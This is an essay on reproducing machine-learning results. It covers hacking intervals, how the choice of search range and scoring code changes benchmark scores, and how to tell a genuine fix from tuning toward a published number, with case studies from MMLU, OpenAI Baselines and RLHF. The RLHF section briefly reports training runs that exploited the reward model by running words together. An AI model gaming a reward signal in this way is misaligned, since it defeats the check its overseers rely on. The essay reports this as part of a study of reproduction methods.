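Suppose the researcher's first pipeline averages 75.5%, with three of its six choices set to the option that raises the score and three to the option that lowers it. The averages for all 64 combinations of settings then range from 73.7% to 77.3%. With a tolerance of half a point, a match requires at least 77.5%, so the best combination of settings alone falls 0.2 points short.

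Scores also vary with the random seed, with a standard deviation of 0.2 points. The original pipeline falls 10 standard deviations short of the published number, too far for any realistic number of seeds to produce a match. The best pipeline's settings close most of that gap and leave it one standard deviation short, so four runs with different seeds give it an even chance of a match.

A researcher can find the best of the 64 pipelines in seven runs by switching one choice at a time and keeping each switch that raises the score. Each switch changes the average score by 0.6 points, while the difference between two runs varies by chance with a standard deviation of only 0.28, so each comparison identifies the better option about 98% of the time. Making each choice by coin toss would produce the best pipeline once in 64 attempts on average.

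Almost any target inside the range is reachable. Neighbouring averages are 0.6 points apart, so a number halfway between two of them is 1.5 standard deviations from each. With a tolerance of 0.1 points, one run of either pipeline has a 14% chance of matching that number, and five runs have about an even chance of producing at least one match. If the six effects differ in size, the 64 pipelines can have 64 different averages, and most of the gaps between them shrink.

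This assumes that each choice has the same effect whatever the others are, which is often false. A learning rate that works well with one schedule can ruin training with another. Suppose two of the six choices overlap: either one raises the score by 0.6 points, but using both raises it no further. The best average is then 76.7%, which is 4 standard deviations short of a match, and reaching a match would take about 22,000 runs. If the two instead reinforce each other and together add 1.8 points rather than 1.2, the best average is 77.9% and an ordinary run matches. So nobody can work out the range by measuring each choice separately and adding up the effects. Switching one choice at a time can also miss a pair that helps only in combination.

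### Hacking intervals

Coker, Rudin and King (2018), in *A Theory of Statistical Inference for Ensuring the Robustness of Scientific Results*, propose reporting the range of results that reasonable choices can produce, which they call a hacking interval. They ask whether another honest researcher who made different but reasonable choices would reach a different conclusion. They use "hacking" in the friendly sense, as in "hackathon".

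To calculate one, the researcher first writes down the acceptable settings, Ψ, and the acceptable adjustments to the data, Φ. For every combination of a setting ψ and an adjustment φ, the researcher fits the model as usual and computes the result, t(ψ, φ). The hacking interval runs from the smallest result to the largest:

[ min t(ψ, φ), max t(ψ, φ) ], over all ψ in Ψ and φ in Φ

No probabilities are involved. In the six-choice example, if t is the average score, the interval is 73.7% to 77.3%.

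Coker and colleagues illustrate this with a method that predicts the value at a new point by averaging the k nearest data points. In their small dataset, k = 5 fits the training data best and gives a prediction of 0.60. If any k from 3 to 7 is acceptable, the prediction ranges from 0.57 to 0.70. A reader who sees only 0.60 doesn't know that another acceptable k could raise the prediction by as much as 0.10 but lower it by at most 0.03.

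A narrow interval makes a result more convincing. Coker and colleagues describe a study of smoking and bone fractures in which researchers could pair smokers with similar non-smokers in many ways. With at least 30 pairs whose outcomes differed, even the least favourable reasonable pairing gave a p-value of 0.003, so the finding did not depend on which reasonable pairing the researchers chose.

The weakness is that somebody has to decide which choices are acceptable. Coker and colleagues admit this, and want papers to defend a range of choices instead of a single one. For k, they suggest taking the smallest and largest values in the field's articles from the past five years. A reproducer who lists the acceptable choices after missing the published number could keep adding options until the interval includes it.

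They also offer a version that needs no list and accepts any model whose error on the data does not exceed a limit. Suppose the data are 1, 2 and 3 and the model is a single constant. The sum of squared errors has a minimum of 2, when the constant is 2. If the limit is 5, every constant from 1 to 3 is acceptable. This version is tidier, but someone has to justify the choice of limit.

Coker and colleagues suggest another use for the interval, which is to compare it with a whole literature. If reasonable choices could give a wide range of answers but the published answers all fall close together, researchers may share a bias. Suppose ten teams reproduce the classifier, could each have got anything from 73.7% to 77.3%, and all report scores between 76.9% and 77.3%. They probably didn't choose their settings blindly. (They might all have copied the same defaults, though, which would also bunch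 the scores together.)

### The search range can pick the winner

Many researchers let a program try many hyperparameter values and keep the best. This looks more objective than choosing values by hand, but the researchers still choose the range the program searches. Cooper, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Hyperparameter Optimization Is Deceiving Us, and How to Stop It*, argue that this choice can determine which of two methods performs better.

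Cooper and colleagues' main example compares three optimizers on CIFAR-10. SGD is the simplest, heavy ball is SGD with momentum (each step carries over part of the previous ones), and Adam adapts its step size separately for each parameter. They first repeated a well-known experiment that searched over learning rates and left Adam's other settings at their defaults. SGD and heavy ball came out more accurate than Adam. When they also searched over ε, a number in Adam's formula that is normally tiny, all three performed about equally well. Statistical significance did not guard against these conflicting conclusions, because the confidence intervals reflected variation between runs and not the choice of which settings to search.

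The second search led Cooper and colleagues to values of ε between 10¹⁰ and 10¹². Adam divides each step by a number that includes ε, and when ε is that large, the divisor is nearly the same for every parameter. Adam then behaves much like heavy ball, so their tie is not very surprising. Someone who favors SGD could reasonably object to the example for this reason, but the objection is about which search range is fair, so it tends to support the general argument.

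Cooper and colleagues make that argument precise by imagining a demon who wants to mislead us. The demon can run any searches within a time budget t, delete any of the records, and hand over the rest. Write B*p* for "we conclude *p*" and ◇ₜ for "the demon can bring this about within an average time t". A procedure is safe from deception if, for every conclusion *p*,

¬(◇ₜ B*p* ∧ ◇ₜ B¬*p*)

The demon must not be able to lead us to *p* if it could equally have led us to the opposite. A procedure that withstands the demon also withstands real researchers' wishful thinking and accidents. In our case, *p* is the claim that the paper's number reproduces. In the six-choice example, a demon with time for a few dozen runs could show us either a match or a miss, so we shouldn't draw a conclusion from whichever one we are shown.

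Their proposed defence is to draw hyperparameters at random, split the trials into groups, and accept a conclusion only if every group supports it. They tested a looser version by running 200 trials per optimizer and repeatedly drawing small samples from them. SGD failed to beat Adam in 78.8% of the draws. A reader who requires 75% agreement would conclude that SGD isn't better, but one who requires 80% would draw no conclusion. The defence guarantees that conclusions are consistent, but they may still be wrong. The proof also needs a limit on how much the permitted search ranges can differ, so here too somebody has to decide what range is reasonable.

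A more recent dispute has the same structure. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers claiming that reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, improves language models' reasoning. Most of the papers reported scores for the models before this training that were well below the official or standardized ones. In quite a few cases, the trained model's reported score was lower than the untrained model's score under a proper evaluation. A better evaluation might have raised the trained model's score too, so this doesn't prove that the training was useless. Only testing both models under the same settings would show how much of the improvement came from a weak baseline.

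### One test, three scores

MMLU is a multiple-choice test for language models that covers 57 subjects, with four possible answers per question. In 2023, users of a public leaderboard noticed that LLaMA-65B, then the leaderboard's top model, scored far below the figure of about 63% in its developers' paper. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* traced the gap to the scoring code.

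There were three programs in common use, and each decided differently what the model had answered:

- The original code, from the test's creators, compares the probabilities that the model gives to the letters A, B, C and D, and takes the highest.
- HELM, from Stanford, has the model produce its answer as text. If the model considers "Zygote" more likely than any of the four letters, it gets no point, even if the correct letter is the most likely of the four.
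- The Harness, which the leaderboard used, compares the probabilities of the complete answers, each consisting of the letter and the text after it.

The prompts differed slightly too. The Harness left out a line naming the subject, for example, and put the word "Choices" before the answers. Hugging Face ran all three programs on the same models and got these percentages:

| Model | Original code | HELM | Harness |
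|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6 | 63.7 | 48.8 |
| LLaMA-30B | 58.4 | 58.3 | 45.7 |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8 | 57.1 | 52.7 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2 | 25.6 | 33.3 |

Changing the scoring code moved LLaMA-65B's score by almost 15 points. LLaMA-65B beats Falcon-40B by 7.8 points with the original code but loses by 3.9 with the Harness. The Harness lowered the strong models' scores but raised GPT-NeoX's by 7 points, so a reproducer couldn't correct for the difference by adding a fixed number of points.

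Hugging Face points out that someone who had retrained LLaMA perfectly and scored it with the Harness would have assumed that the training had gone badly wrong. They might have spent weeks looking for a nonexistent bug in their code.

The table also shows that two implementations can match on one model even though they work differently. HELM and the original code agree to within 0.1 points on LLaMA-65B but are 1.3 points apart on Falcon-40B. In a Hugging Face discussion, a user reported that a different script gave LLaMA-65B about 63%, which looks like a successful reproduction. The same script gave Falcon-40B only 49%, and another participant replied that it didn't follow the original method. In a separate thread there, a participant noted that LLaMA's developers mentioned custom prompts without disclosing them, so outsiders couldn't check them.

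Standardizing the test helps, but some exceptions remain. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) reran the major models with the same prompts and compared the results with the developers' own scores, but had to use different prompts for Claude.

### Gaps from settings and hosting

Newer models have more settings to get wrong. *Evaluation is All You Need* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) changed one setting at a time on four small reasoning models from DeepSeek. The study averaged the scores of 64 answers per question, and repeating an evaluation with nothing changed moved the score by at most 1.4 points.

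On the AIME mathematics problems, using a different version of the questions changed scores by up to 3.9 points. The versions differ mainly in how they describe diagrams. Putting the instruction before the question instead of after it changed scores by less than 2 points, and so did splitting the model across two processors.

The largest effects were on GPQA Diamond, a science test with 198 multiple-choice questions. Its creators don't fix the order of the answers, but some evaluation programs always put the correct one first. With the correct answer first, Zhu and colleagues measured scores 2.2 to 6.5 points above DeepSeek's official results. Moving it to another position usually lowered scores by more than 5 points, so its placement may well explain most of the excess. On AIME'24 the same models scored within 2.3 points of the official results, which suggests that the problem was specific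 to the GPQA setup.

Hochlehnert and colleagues, whose seed experiments used similar models, also varied the settings. Temperature controls how random the model's word choices are, and top_p controls how many unlikely words it considers. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* adds figures for agents, whose scores depend on the scaffold and on the programming interface (API) through which the evaluator reaches the model. The largest differences were:

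| What changed | Largest difference in points | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature, from 0 to 1 | 15 | Hochlehnert and colleagues |
| top_p, from 0 to 1 | 8 | Hochlehnert and colleagues |
| Computer cluster | 8 | Hochlehnert and colleagues |
| Scaffold, on software problems | 15 | Epoch AI |
| API, on simulated customer service | 23 | MiniMax, cited by Epoch AI |

These are the worst cases among several models and tests, so typical effects are smaller. Some of the differences are also partly luck. If each cluster's score on the 30 AIME'24 problems is an average of ten runs, the best and worst of five identical clusters would differ by around 4 points by chance.

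Hosting is harder to check because the reproducer may not control it. Many companies run open-weight models on their own servers, and not all of them do so correctly. Epoch AI found that some companies cut answers short and that on one route the reasoning-effort setting never reached the model, so all three effort levels performed the same.

vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* follows one such gap to its causes. Kimi K2, a model from the company Moonshot AI, can make tool calls, which are structured requests to run an outside program such as a search engine. On a test of 4,000 requests, Moonshot's own service produced 1,286 valid tool calls. An engineer who ran the published model with vLLM, a popular program for serving language models, got 218.

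There were three faults. vLLM dropped a parameter, so the prompt ended without the marker that tells the model to begin its reply. Empty messages turned into a stray piece of code in the middle of the prompt. And vLLM rejected tool calls whose labels were in a slightly different format. These effects weren't independent either, because the model wrote fewer odd labels once the first two faults were fixed. After all the repairs, the count rose to about 1,000, which closed nearly three-quarters of the gap.

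In *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, published with the Kimi K2.6 model in 2026, Moonshot reports that wrong temperature and top_p values caused a significant portion of the strange benchmark scores that users had sent in. It also found widespread differences between its own service and those of other companies.

### Targets outside the range

The last quarter of the Kimi gap arose because the model sometimes called tools that weren't included in the request. Moonshot's service has a component that prevents this. vLLM lacked one at the time, so no setting in vLLM would have produced the official number. The engineer could only build the missing component or report the lower score.

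Other gaps close only if the reproducer does something indefensible, such as choosing the checkpoint with the best test score when the paper's authors didn't. Such choices don't belong in the hacking interval, even though they would widen it. Whether a defensible setting becomes suspect because it produces a match is a separate question.

Suppose the published score for the classifier had been 81.0%. The best of the 64 pipelines averages 77.3%, which is 3.2 points, or 16 standard deviations, below the edge of the tolerance. The researcher can stop adjusting those six choices, because none of them will help. Either there is a seventh choice that nobody has thought of, or the code has a bug that lowers all 64 scores, or the published number is wrong.

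Coker and colleagues examined COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Some people's COMPAS scores fell outside the hacking interval, so no model that the researchers considered reasonable would have produced those scores. They took this as evidence that the scores may sometimes be calculated incorrectly. They may be right, but the result depends on their dataset and their definition of reasonable, and COMPAS could be using information that they didn't have.

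LLaMA's MMLU score is the counterexample. A reproducer who had listed every training setting but had not examined the scoring code would have concluded that 63% was far out of reach, even though the published number was fine.

Unreported settings sometimes make it impossible to tell what caused a gap. Anthropic reported 65% on GPQA Diamond for a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet released in October 2024, while Epoch AI averaged 55% over 16 runs, with an uncertainty of 3 points. Epoch AI attributes the gap to differences in settings, but it can't say which ones because evaluators often don't publish their prompt or temperature. When it later varied both for a newer model on the same test, the averages ranged from 74% to 80%, which was within the noise. If Claude was no more sensitive than that, prompt and temperature wouldn't explain a 10-point gap, but Epoch AI says that prompts used to matter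 more, so they might explain it.

With six free choices, it's easy to find a pipeline that matches a single published score. The paper's other scores can help test that pipeline, which has to match them without further adjustment. The script that matched the LLaMA-65B score failed this test on Falcon-40B, where it scored about 7 points below the original code.

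## Telling a legitimate fix from tuning toward agreement

Suppose the researcher changes one line of the classifier's code and the score rises from 75.5% to 78.0%. The change is a legitimate fix if the reasons for it would be just as good if the score had not changed. It is tuning toward agreement if the researcher chose or kept it because it brought the score closer to the published number. The edited line may be identical in both cases, so readers have to look at the reasons to tell which it was.

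### Five tests and where they fail

The most direct test is to ask whether the researcher would have kept the change if it had moved the score away from the target. Someone who corrects a cropping mistake should keep the correction even if accuracy falls, whereas someone who tries another way of resizing images and loses a point will probably switch back. But even the researcher can only guess what they would have done. The answer also depends more on the researcher than on whether the change is correct. A researcher who would have dropped an unhelpful fix may still have made a correct one, and a scrupulous researcher can "fix" code that was already right. The test works better as a rule for future changes, where the researcher decides whether to keep a change before running it.

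Support from the paper, the original code or the authors is easier for an outsider to check. But it only shows what the authors did, and they may have made a mistake. The sources can also disagree, as with the paper whose learning rate differed from the one in its code. A researcher who has seen the scores from both learning rates can then cite whichever source gives the better score.

A change can also pass a check that doesn't use the target. When Wang and colleagues' agent ran code that mislabelled the validation images, anyone who printed the labels could have seen the fault without knowing the published loss. Such a check gives the best evidence that something was broken, but it helps much less in choosing between two options that both work. Two resizing methods can both produce sensible pictures, and all 64 pipelines in the earlier example would pass any reasonable inspection.

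Another test is whether the researcher predicted the size of the effect before the run. Predicting only the direction is too easy, because a useless edit raises the score half the time, and more often if the previous run was unlucky. Suppose the cropping mistake affects 500 of the 10,000 test pictures. The model gets 150 of those right (30%) and 7,400 of the other 9,500 (77.9%), which makes 75.5% overall. If the badly cropped pictures are no harder than the rest, correcting them should add about 240 right answers and bring the score to 77.9%. The model hasn't changed, so its answers on the other 9,500 pictures should stay the same. If the score rises because of those pictures instead, the explanation is wrong, however close the total is to 78.0%. Many real bugs have effects that nobody can work out beforehand, though, so a missing prediction isn't a reason to reject a fix.

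Finally, the change may also improve agreement on the paper's other results. Checking for this is a good way to catch a setting that the researcher picked to match a single number, because a learning rate that happens to give 78.0% on one dataset is unlikely to give the right score on three more. The check works poorly for changes that raise all scores together. If every result in the paper is 2 points too high because of leaked test images, a reproducer who trains for longer and gains 2 points everywhere will match them all. A correct fix can also fail the check, since removing one error may expose another that it had been cancelling.

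None of the five is sufficient. A check that doesn't use the published number is the most useful for deciding whether code is correct, and the authors' files are the most useful for deciding whether it is faithful to the original. If a change has neither kind of support, it is sensible to call it a choice of setting and also report the score without it.

### A bug found because of a miss is still a bug

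A repair can be legitimate even if a disappointing score prompted it. Distrusting every such repair, as some people do, is too strict because it confuses how the researcher found the bug with what shows that it is one. The philosopher Worrall, defending explanations made to fit known facts, points out that Adams and Leverrier devised their theory specifically to account for irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. They proposed that an unseen planet was pulling on it. The evidence that persuaded everyone came later, when observers saw Neptune through a telescope.

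The cropping mistake is similar. The researcher went looking for it because 75.5% was too low, but the evidence for it is a set of badly cropped pictures, which would look just as bad if the score had been 78.0%.

The bias comes from errors the researcher never looks for. In the earlier example with three bugs, both repairs that led to a false match could pass all five tests. The tests can therefore show that a change is legitimate, but to judge the score, a reader also needs to know how hard the researcher looked for errors whose repair would move it away from the published number.

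A researcher's hopes matter because they affect which repairs the researcher goes on to look for, and the final score depends on all the repairs made. Objecting to the use of motives is still reasonable, and philosophers have had a similar argument about scientific theories. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) quotes Jarrett Leplin's view that a theorist's hopes and intentions have no bearing on how well supported the theory is. The same reasoning applies to a single repair, which is right or wrong whatever the researcher hoped.

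### Recovering a learning rate from the score

Suppose the paper doesn't give a learning rate. The researcher tries eight plausible values, and one of them, 0.0003, gives 78.0%. This match doesn't establish that the authors used 0.0003 or that their result reproduces.

The first conclusion may well be true, but the second doesn't follow. The researcher picked 0.0003 because it gave 78.0%, so agreement was certain as long as any of the eight rates could reach the target. A number used to choose a setting can't also confirm the result from that setting.

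Philosophers have long argued about this kind of double use, and not all of them accept the last sentence as it stands. They distinguish evidence that a theory predicts from evidence that it accommodates, which is evidence the inventor built the theory to fit. Votsis, in *Objectivity in Confirmation*, quotes Hitchcock and Sober's reason for being suspicious of accommodation: "Accommodation is easy". Ronald Giere held that facts used to build a hypothesis give it no support at all, since they "had no chance of refuting the hypothesis".

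Colin Howson replied that this can't be right in general. Suppose an urn holds black and white tickets in an unknown proportion. We draw a ticket 1,000 times, putting it back each time, get black 300 times, and propose that about 30% of the tickets are black. The data support that hypothesis very well, even though we built it from them.

The urn is a good counterexample to Giere, but it works because we already know that *some* proportion is correct and that the draws are fair. Similarly, someone who already knows that the authors ran their experiment properly can infer the learning rate from the score. The reproducer usually doesn't know this, because they are still trying to find out whether the published number is right.

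Worrall draws roughly this distinction in a passage quoted in *Climate Models, Calibration, and Confirmation* (Steele and Werndl, 2013). He says that data used to construct a specific theory within an already accepted framework support the theory but not the framework. In the classifier example, 78.0% supports the claim that the authors used 0.0003, given that their number is right, but gives no support to the claim that their number is right.

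Steele and Werndl think this is too strong as a general rule. They study climate models, in which scientists often set an uncertain quantity, such as the cooling effect of airborne particles, by fitting the model to past temperatures. Many climate scientists hold that the same temperatures can't then count in the model's favour. Steele and Werndl answer that, in Bayesian terms, they can. A general hypothesis gets credit for the evidence according to how probable it made that evidence, averaged over all the values its free setting might have taken. For the classifier, with r standing for the learning rate, this is

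P(78.0 | honest) = Σ P(78.0 | r) × P(r | honest)

where "honest" means that the authors ran the experiment as they described it and reported a typical score.

The second factor can matter a lot, as an invented example shows. Suppose the reproducer has run each of the eight learning rates enough times to know its average score, and only 0.0003 comes within half a point of the published 78.0%. If the authors were equally likely to have used any of the eight, an honest paper had about a 1 in 8 chance (12.5%) of reporting a score in that range. If a wrong number was equally likely to fall anywhere between 70% and 80%, it had a 10% chance of landing in the same one-point range. The agreement therefore favours an honest paper by only 1.25 to 1, which is close to the zero support Worrall would assign it.

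But if the authors say they tuned the learning rate, and 0.0003 is the best of the eight on validation data, an honest paper would almost certainly report about 78.0%. The agreement therefore favours an honest paper by nearly 10 to 1. If another rate gives 81%, an honest paper should have reported 81%, so the agreement at 0.0003 is a reason for suspicion.

So Steele and Werndl are right that double use isn't always worthless, but the support in the good case comes from the reason for expecting 0.0003, which the researcher could have written down without looking at the target. That support also counts only once. After using 78.0% to settle on 0.0003, the researcher can't run 0.0003 again, get 78.0% again and multiply 10 by 10. Steele and Werndl compare this mistake to a detective who names a suspect because of an earring at the crime scene, then becomes even more certain because of the same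 earring.

If the paper reports more than one number, the researcher can more simply use one score to recover the learning rate, fix that rate, and see whether the remaining scores match. Worrall thinks something like this really happens when the same data seem to serve for both tuning and confirmation, with part of the data setting the free values and the rest confirming. Steele and Werndl object that splitting the data can throw away information about those values. In a later article, *The diversity of model tuning practices in climate science*, Steele and Werndl (2016) accept that cross-validation, which fits a model on one part of the data and tests it on another, supports part of the intuition against using the same data twice. For a reproduction, the lost information seems a minor drawback, because a reader can quickly check a split but can't easily check somebody's prior probabilities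 for learning rates.

A thought experiment by Patrick Maher gives another reason to prefer settings that the researcher fixed beforehand. One person watches 99 coin tosses, recites the results and predicts that the hundredth will be heads. Another writes down predictions for all 100 tosses in advance, including heads for the hundredth, and gets the first 99 right. The second person deserves more trust because 99 correct predictions are strong evidence of a reliable method. Similarly, code that matches the published number on its first run, with every setting fixed beforehand, is a better guide to the method's score on a new dataset than code that matched after its author adjusted it eight times.

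### Restored bugs, emailed tricks and hardware faults

Suppose a researcher writes the classifier from scratch and gets 76.0%, then finds that the paper's released code lets some test pictures leak into the training data. Copying the leak into the new code raises the score to 78.0%. The original code strongly supports the change, and the change may well help the reproduction match the paper's other results too. It clearly fails only the check that ignores the published number, because test pictures don't belong in the training data whatever the score.

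Whether restoring the bug is legitimate depends on what the researcher is trying to find out. It is a very good experiment for learning where the published 78.0% came from, much better than just noting that the code has a leak, but the restored score gives no support for the method. The researcher should report both 78.0% with the leak and 76.0% without it. Reporting only the 78.0% would be tuning toward agreement, even though the researcher copied the authors faithfully.

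A trick that the authors suggest by email is harder to judge. Suppose they reply that they averaged the model's weights over the last ten passes through the data, which the paper doesn't mention, and doing the same raises the researcher's score from 75.5% to 78.0%. The authors know best what they did. But if the researcher wrote "we only get 75.5%, what are we missing?", the search is still selective, because the authors will try to remember things that raise scores and not other unusual things they may have done that lowered theirs.

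It is better to email a request for the complete configuration without mentioning the score. A settings file from before publication is better evidence than a recollection. If the original work did use weight averaging, the researcher has reproduced the method with weight averaging and should also publish the 75.5% obtained without it, because the technique accounts for 2.5 points. If the original authors used weight averaging for their own classifier but not for the baseline, their claim to have a better method may not hold up even though their number reproduces.

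In the last case, a run scores 75.5%, the researcher suspects that a processor was faulty, and a new run with a new seed scores 77.8%. It is legitimate to discard results from a faulty processor, but the evidence for the fault should come from somewhere other than the score, such as an error log, a failed memory test or a loss that suddenly became infinite. The researcher should also check the logs of runs that matched, since faults can affect those too. The rerun should use the old seed on a working machine, because a new seed adds another chance of a lucky score. In the earlier example where the published number was 2 points too high, allowing one rerun with a new seed after a miss raises the chance of a false match from 6% to 12%.

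### The experimenters' regress

Several of these judgements rely on a way to check the code without using the published number. The sociologist Harry Collins has argued that no such check exists at the frontier of science. Collins calls this argument the experimenters' regress, and Franklin (1998) sets it out in *Experiment in Physics*. A correct result is one that comes from a properly working apparatus, but a properly working apparatus is one that gives correct results, so scientists who don't yet know the correct result can't tell whether their apparatus works.

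Collins's main example is the search for gravitational waves. Joseph Weber claimed to have detected them, but six other experiments failed to. *Experimenter's Regress* (Voleti, 2021) quotes Collins as saying that physicists couldn't know whether they had built a good detector until it produced the correct outcome, and couldn't know the correct outcome until they had a good detector. Collins concludes that scientists escape this circle by negotiation, in which careers and social interests play a part, rather than by applying agreed rules of evidence.

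Reproducers who have only a paper face a version of this circle. They use the published 78.0% to check their code, and their code to check the 78.0%. Stopping when the two agree is a bad way out, because it assumes that the published number is correct.

Franklin replies that calibration gives physicists a better way out. Before trusting a new instrument, they check that it reproduces something they already know. For example, they can point a new spectrometer at hydrogen and look for a well-known series of lines. In the gravitational-wave dispute, Weber's critics injected sound pulses of known energy into their detectors and detected them, but Weber's own method of analysis couldn't detect such pulses.

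The critics did several other things that a reproducer could copy:

- They exchanged data and analysis programs, so that each group's result didn't depend on its own code.
- They ran Weber's preferred method of analysis on their own data and still found nothing.
- They examined his program, which contained an error, later admitted, that produced false coincidences between his two detectors.

Weber had also reported coincidences between recordings made four hours apart, which a passing wave could not have caused. An analysis that finds a signal where there can't be one has a serious problem, regardless of its other results.

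Collins answers the argument from calibration by pointing out that using sound pulses as a substitute assumes a detector responds to them as it would to a gravitational wave, which was part of what the physicists were arguing about. The objection has some force, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Experiment in Physics* includes Franklin's view that the gravitational-wave case is untypical, since in most experiments nobody doubts that the substitute signal is adequate. Collins also grants that some devices escape the circle. A physicist he studied had great trouble building copies of a type of laser, but it was always clear when one worked, because a working laser could vaporize concrete.

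*Conflicting Expert Testimony and the Search for Gravitational Waves* (2022) treats the dispute over gravitational waves as both social and evidential. It argues that the experimental evidence alone may not have forced an end to the dispute, but that physicists also had good reasons to find one side more credible.

Machine learning code is usually more like the laser than the gravitational-wave detector, because a researcher can check it without using the published 78.0. The researcher can shuffle the training labels and retrain. A two-label classifier should then score about 50% on a balanced test set, and if it still scores 70%, information is leaking from somewhere. The researcher can also train on twenty pictures and check that the model memorises them, or use the same program to run an older method whose score many groups have confirmed.

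Collins's objection still applies when a calibration differs too much from the real task, because a calibration tests only the parts of the program that it uses. Suppose the researcher checks the program on CIFAR-10, whose pictures are tiny and need no cropping, and then runs it on large photographs. The check never runs the faulty cropping code, so the program passes with the bug still in it.

Calibration can also become tuning. Franklin discusses Giacomo Morpurgo, who looked for particles with a charge of one-third or two-thirds of the electron's. His apparatus at first gave a continuous range of charges. He adjusted it, found that moving two metal plates further apart left only whole-number charges, and reported that he had found no fractional ones. The sociologist Andrew Pickering describes this as making the apparatus and the theories support each other. Franklin says Morpurgo was right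 to distrust an apparatus that failed to reproduce the whole-number charges physicists had measured for decades.

Franklin's defence of the first step is convincing, since neither of the competing theories predicted a continuous spread of charges, so the apparatus was giving a wrong result whichever theory was true. The decision to stop is less clearly justified, because one of the theories predicted whole-number charges. It is unclear whether Morpurgo would have stopped adjusting as readily if he had measured charges in thirds.

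The same article describes a plainer case of stopping once the numbers agree. Einstein and de Haas were measuring the electron's gyromagnetic ratio, which relates its magnetism to its rotation. They stopped looking for systematic errors when they got a value of 1, which agreed with their theory. Because the quantity mattered, other physicists measured it many more times and settled on a value that disagreed with the theory. Most machine learning papers don't attract that many repeat measurements.

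### The fish missing from Seaquest

OpenAI (2017) described some of its mistakes when it released *OpenAI Baselines*, a set of programs meant to perform as well as published reinforcement learning methods. The first release included DQN, a DeepMind method that learns to play Atari games from screen images.

OpenAI's version did badly at the game Seaquest. The team looked at the images the program was receiving and found no fish in them. The code converted the screen to grey to save computation, and a wrong coefficient for green had made the fish disappear. OpenAI corrected the coefficient, which made the fish visible again.

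The repair is a very clear case of a legitimate fix. A poor score prompted the search, but the repair is justified regardless of the score because fish are part of the game and a player should be able to see them.

Another correction took more thought because the DQN paper describes clipping "the error term from the update" to between −1 and 1, which can mean two things. For an error δ, the usual loss is δ²/2, and its slope, δ, determines how strongly the program corrects itself. Clipping δ inside the loss makes the loss flat beyond ±1, so an error of 3 has a slope of 0 and the program learns nothing from its largest errors. If the slope is clipped instead, an error of 3 has a slope of 1 and the program still learns from it. This second method is equivalent to using the Huber loss.

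OpenAI says the second reading is correct and recommends checking that the gradients look as expected. This argument doesn't depend on DeepMind's scores. It doesn't prove what DeepMind did, because authors can make mistakes, but it would be strange to recommend a method as helpful if it ignores its largest errors.

The weakest support is for a change to epsilon, the fraction of moves that the program makes at random to explore. In the final version, epsilon falls to 10% over the first million steps and to 1% over the next 24 million. OpenAI's stated reason is that this schedule had "a huge impact on performance". But until a team's scores reach the published ones, any improvement in performance also moves them toward the target. In OpenAI's favour, it fixed the known bugs before tuning, and warned that tuning buggy code is likely to produce settings that compensate for the bugs. It also wanted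 strong baselines for other researchers to compare their methods with, and for that purpose a well-tuned program is better than a faithful copy of a badly tuned one.

OpenAI wrote in its notes to the code that the scores ended up "roughly on par" with published ones. It doesn't report whether it kept looking for bugs after that. It does say that the team found most of the bugs by rereading the code several times and asking what could go wrong with each line, a method that works just as well after the scores match. In a sample of ten popular reimplementations of reinforcement learning algorithms, six had subtle bugs that their authors confirmed, and some of the bugs made reported scores higher than the true ones. A reproducer who looks for errors only after a low score is unlikely to find bugs that inflate scores.

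### Reproducing a trend in summaries

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to produce text that people prefer. People compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to predict their choices. The language model then learns to get high scores from the reward model, often with an algorithm called PPO. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) set out to reproduce OpenAI's 2020 work on summarising Reddit posts.

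Huang and colleagues wanted to reproduce a trend from OpenAI's results, in which larger models wrote better summaries, using models with 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. It is hard to tune toward a trend by accident, because a change that helps one size may not help another. But a trend across three sizes is also easy to match, because they would fall in the right order one time in six by chance, and most people would expect larger models to do better anyway.

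There was no single missed number to explain, but other groups had struggled to reproduce OpenAI's RLHF methods, and Huang and colleagues list more than 20 details that matter. They took many of these from the original code. For example, the paper gives the spread of the reward model's initial weights as 1/(d + 1), where d is the width of the model, while the code uses 1/√(d + 1). Huang and colleagues call this a typo and follow the code. (The two may not even conflict. Many people specify a normal distribution by its variance, and a variance of 1/(d + 1) is the same thing as a standard deviation of 1/√(d + 1).)

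Other details are educated guesses, and the paper presents them that way. OpenAI's released model always ended its summaries within 48 tokens. Huang and colleagues suspect that OpenAI gave a fixed score of −1 to any summary without an end-of-text marker, as related work had done. They also argue for this penalty regardless of what OpenAI did, because the reward model learns to score only the end-of-text marker and its score for a summary without one is meaningless.

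Huang and colleagues removed a degree of freedom in how they chose the learning rate. OpenAI had searched for good learning rates separately at each of the three stages of training, whereas Huang and colleagues used a single value, 0.000003, for every stage and model size. This departs from the original, but it leaves far less room for tuning toward agreement than three separate searches would.

The trend appeared, with the reward models' accuracy on held-out comparisons rising from 62.8% to 66.9% to 68.9% as size increased. GPT-3.5, acting as judge, preferred the best 6.9-billion-parameter model's summaries to human-written ones nearly 80% of the time. Huang and colleagues trained each model with four seeds and reported the runs that failed. Two of the runs with the smallest model had learned to score well on the reward model by running words together without spaces, and GPT-3.5 preferred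 their summaries less than 20% of the time. Huang and colleagues could easily have called these two runs broken and replaced them.

Huang and colleagues kept checking after they reached an 80% win rate, when someone who cared only about agreement could have stopped. The trained models wrote longer summaries, and GPT-3.5 might have rated them higher just for their length. When Huang and colleagues compared summaries of similar length, the models trained with PPO still beat those that had only learned to imitate human summaries. They also tested reward whitening, an optional step that rescales the rewards. It lowered the win rate, but most of the difference disappeared once they controlled for length.

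### Two scaling laws and three mistakes

The best-documented of these histories began with two published numbers that contradicted each other. Someone with a fixed amount of computation, C, can train a large language model on a little text or a small one on a lot. The best size, N*, grows with C according to

N* ∝ C^a

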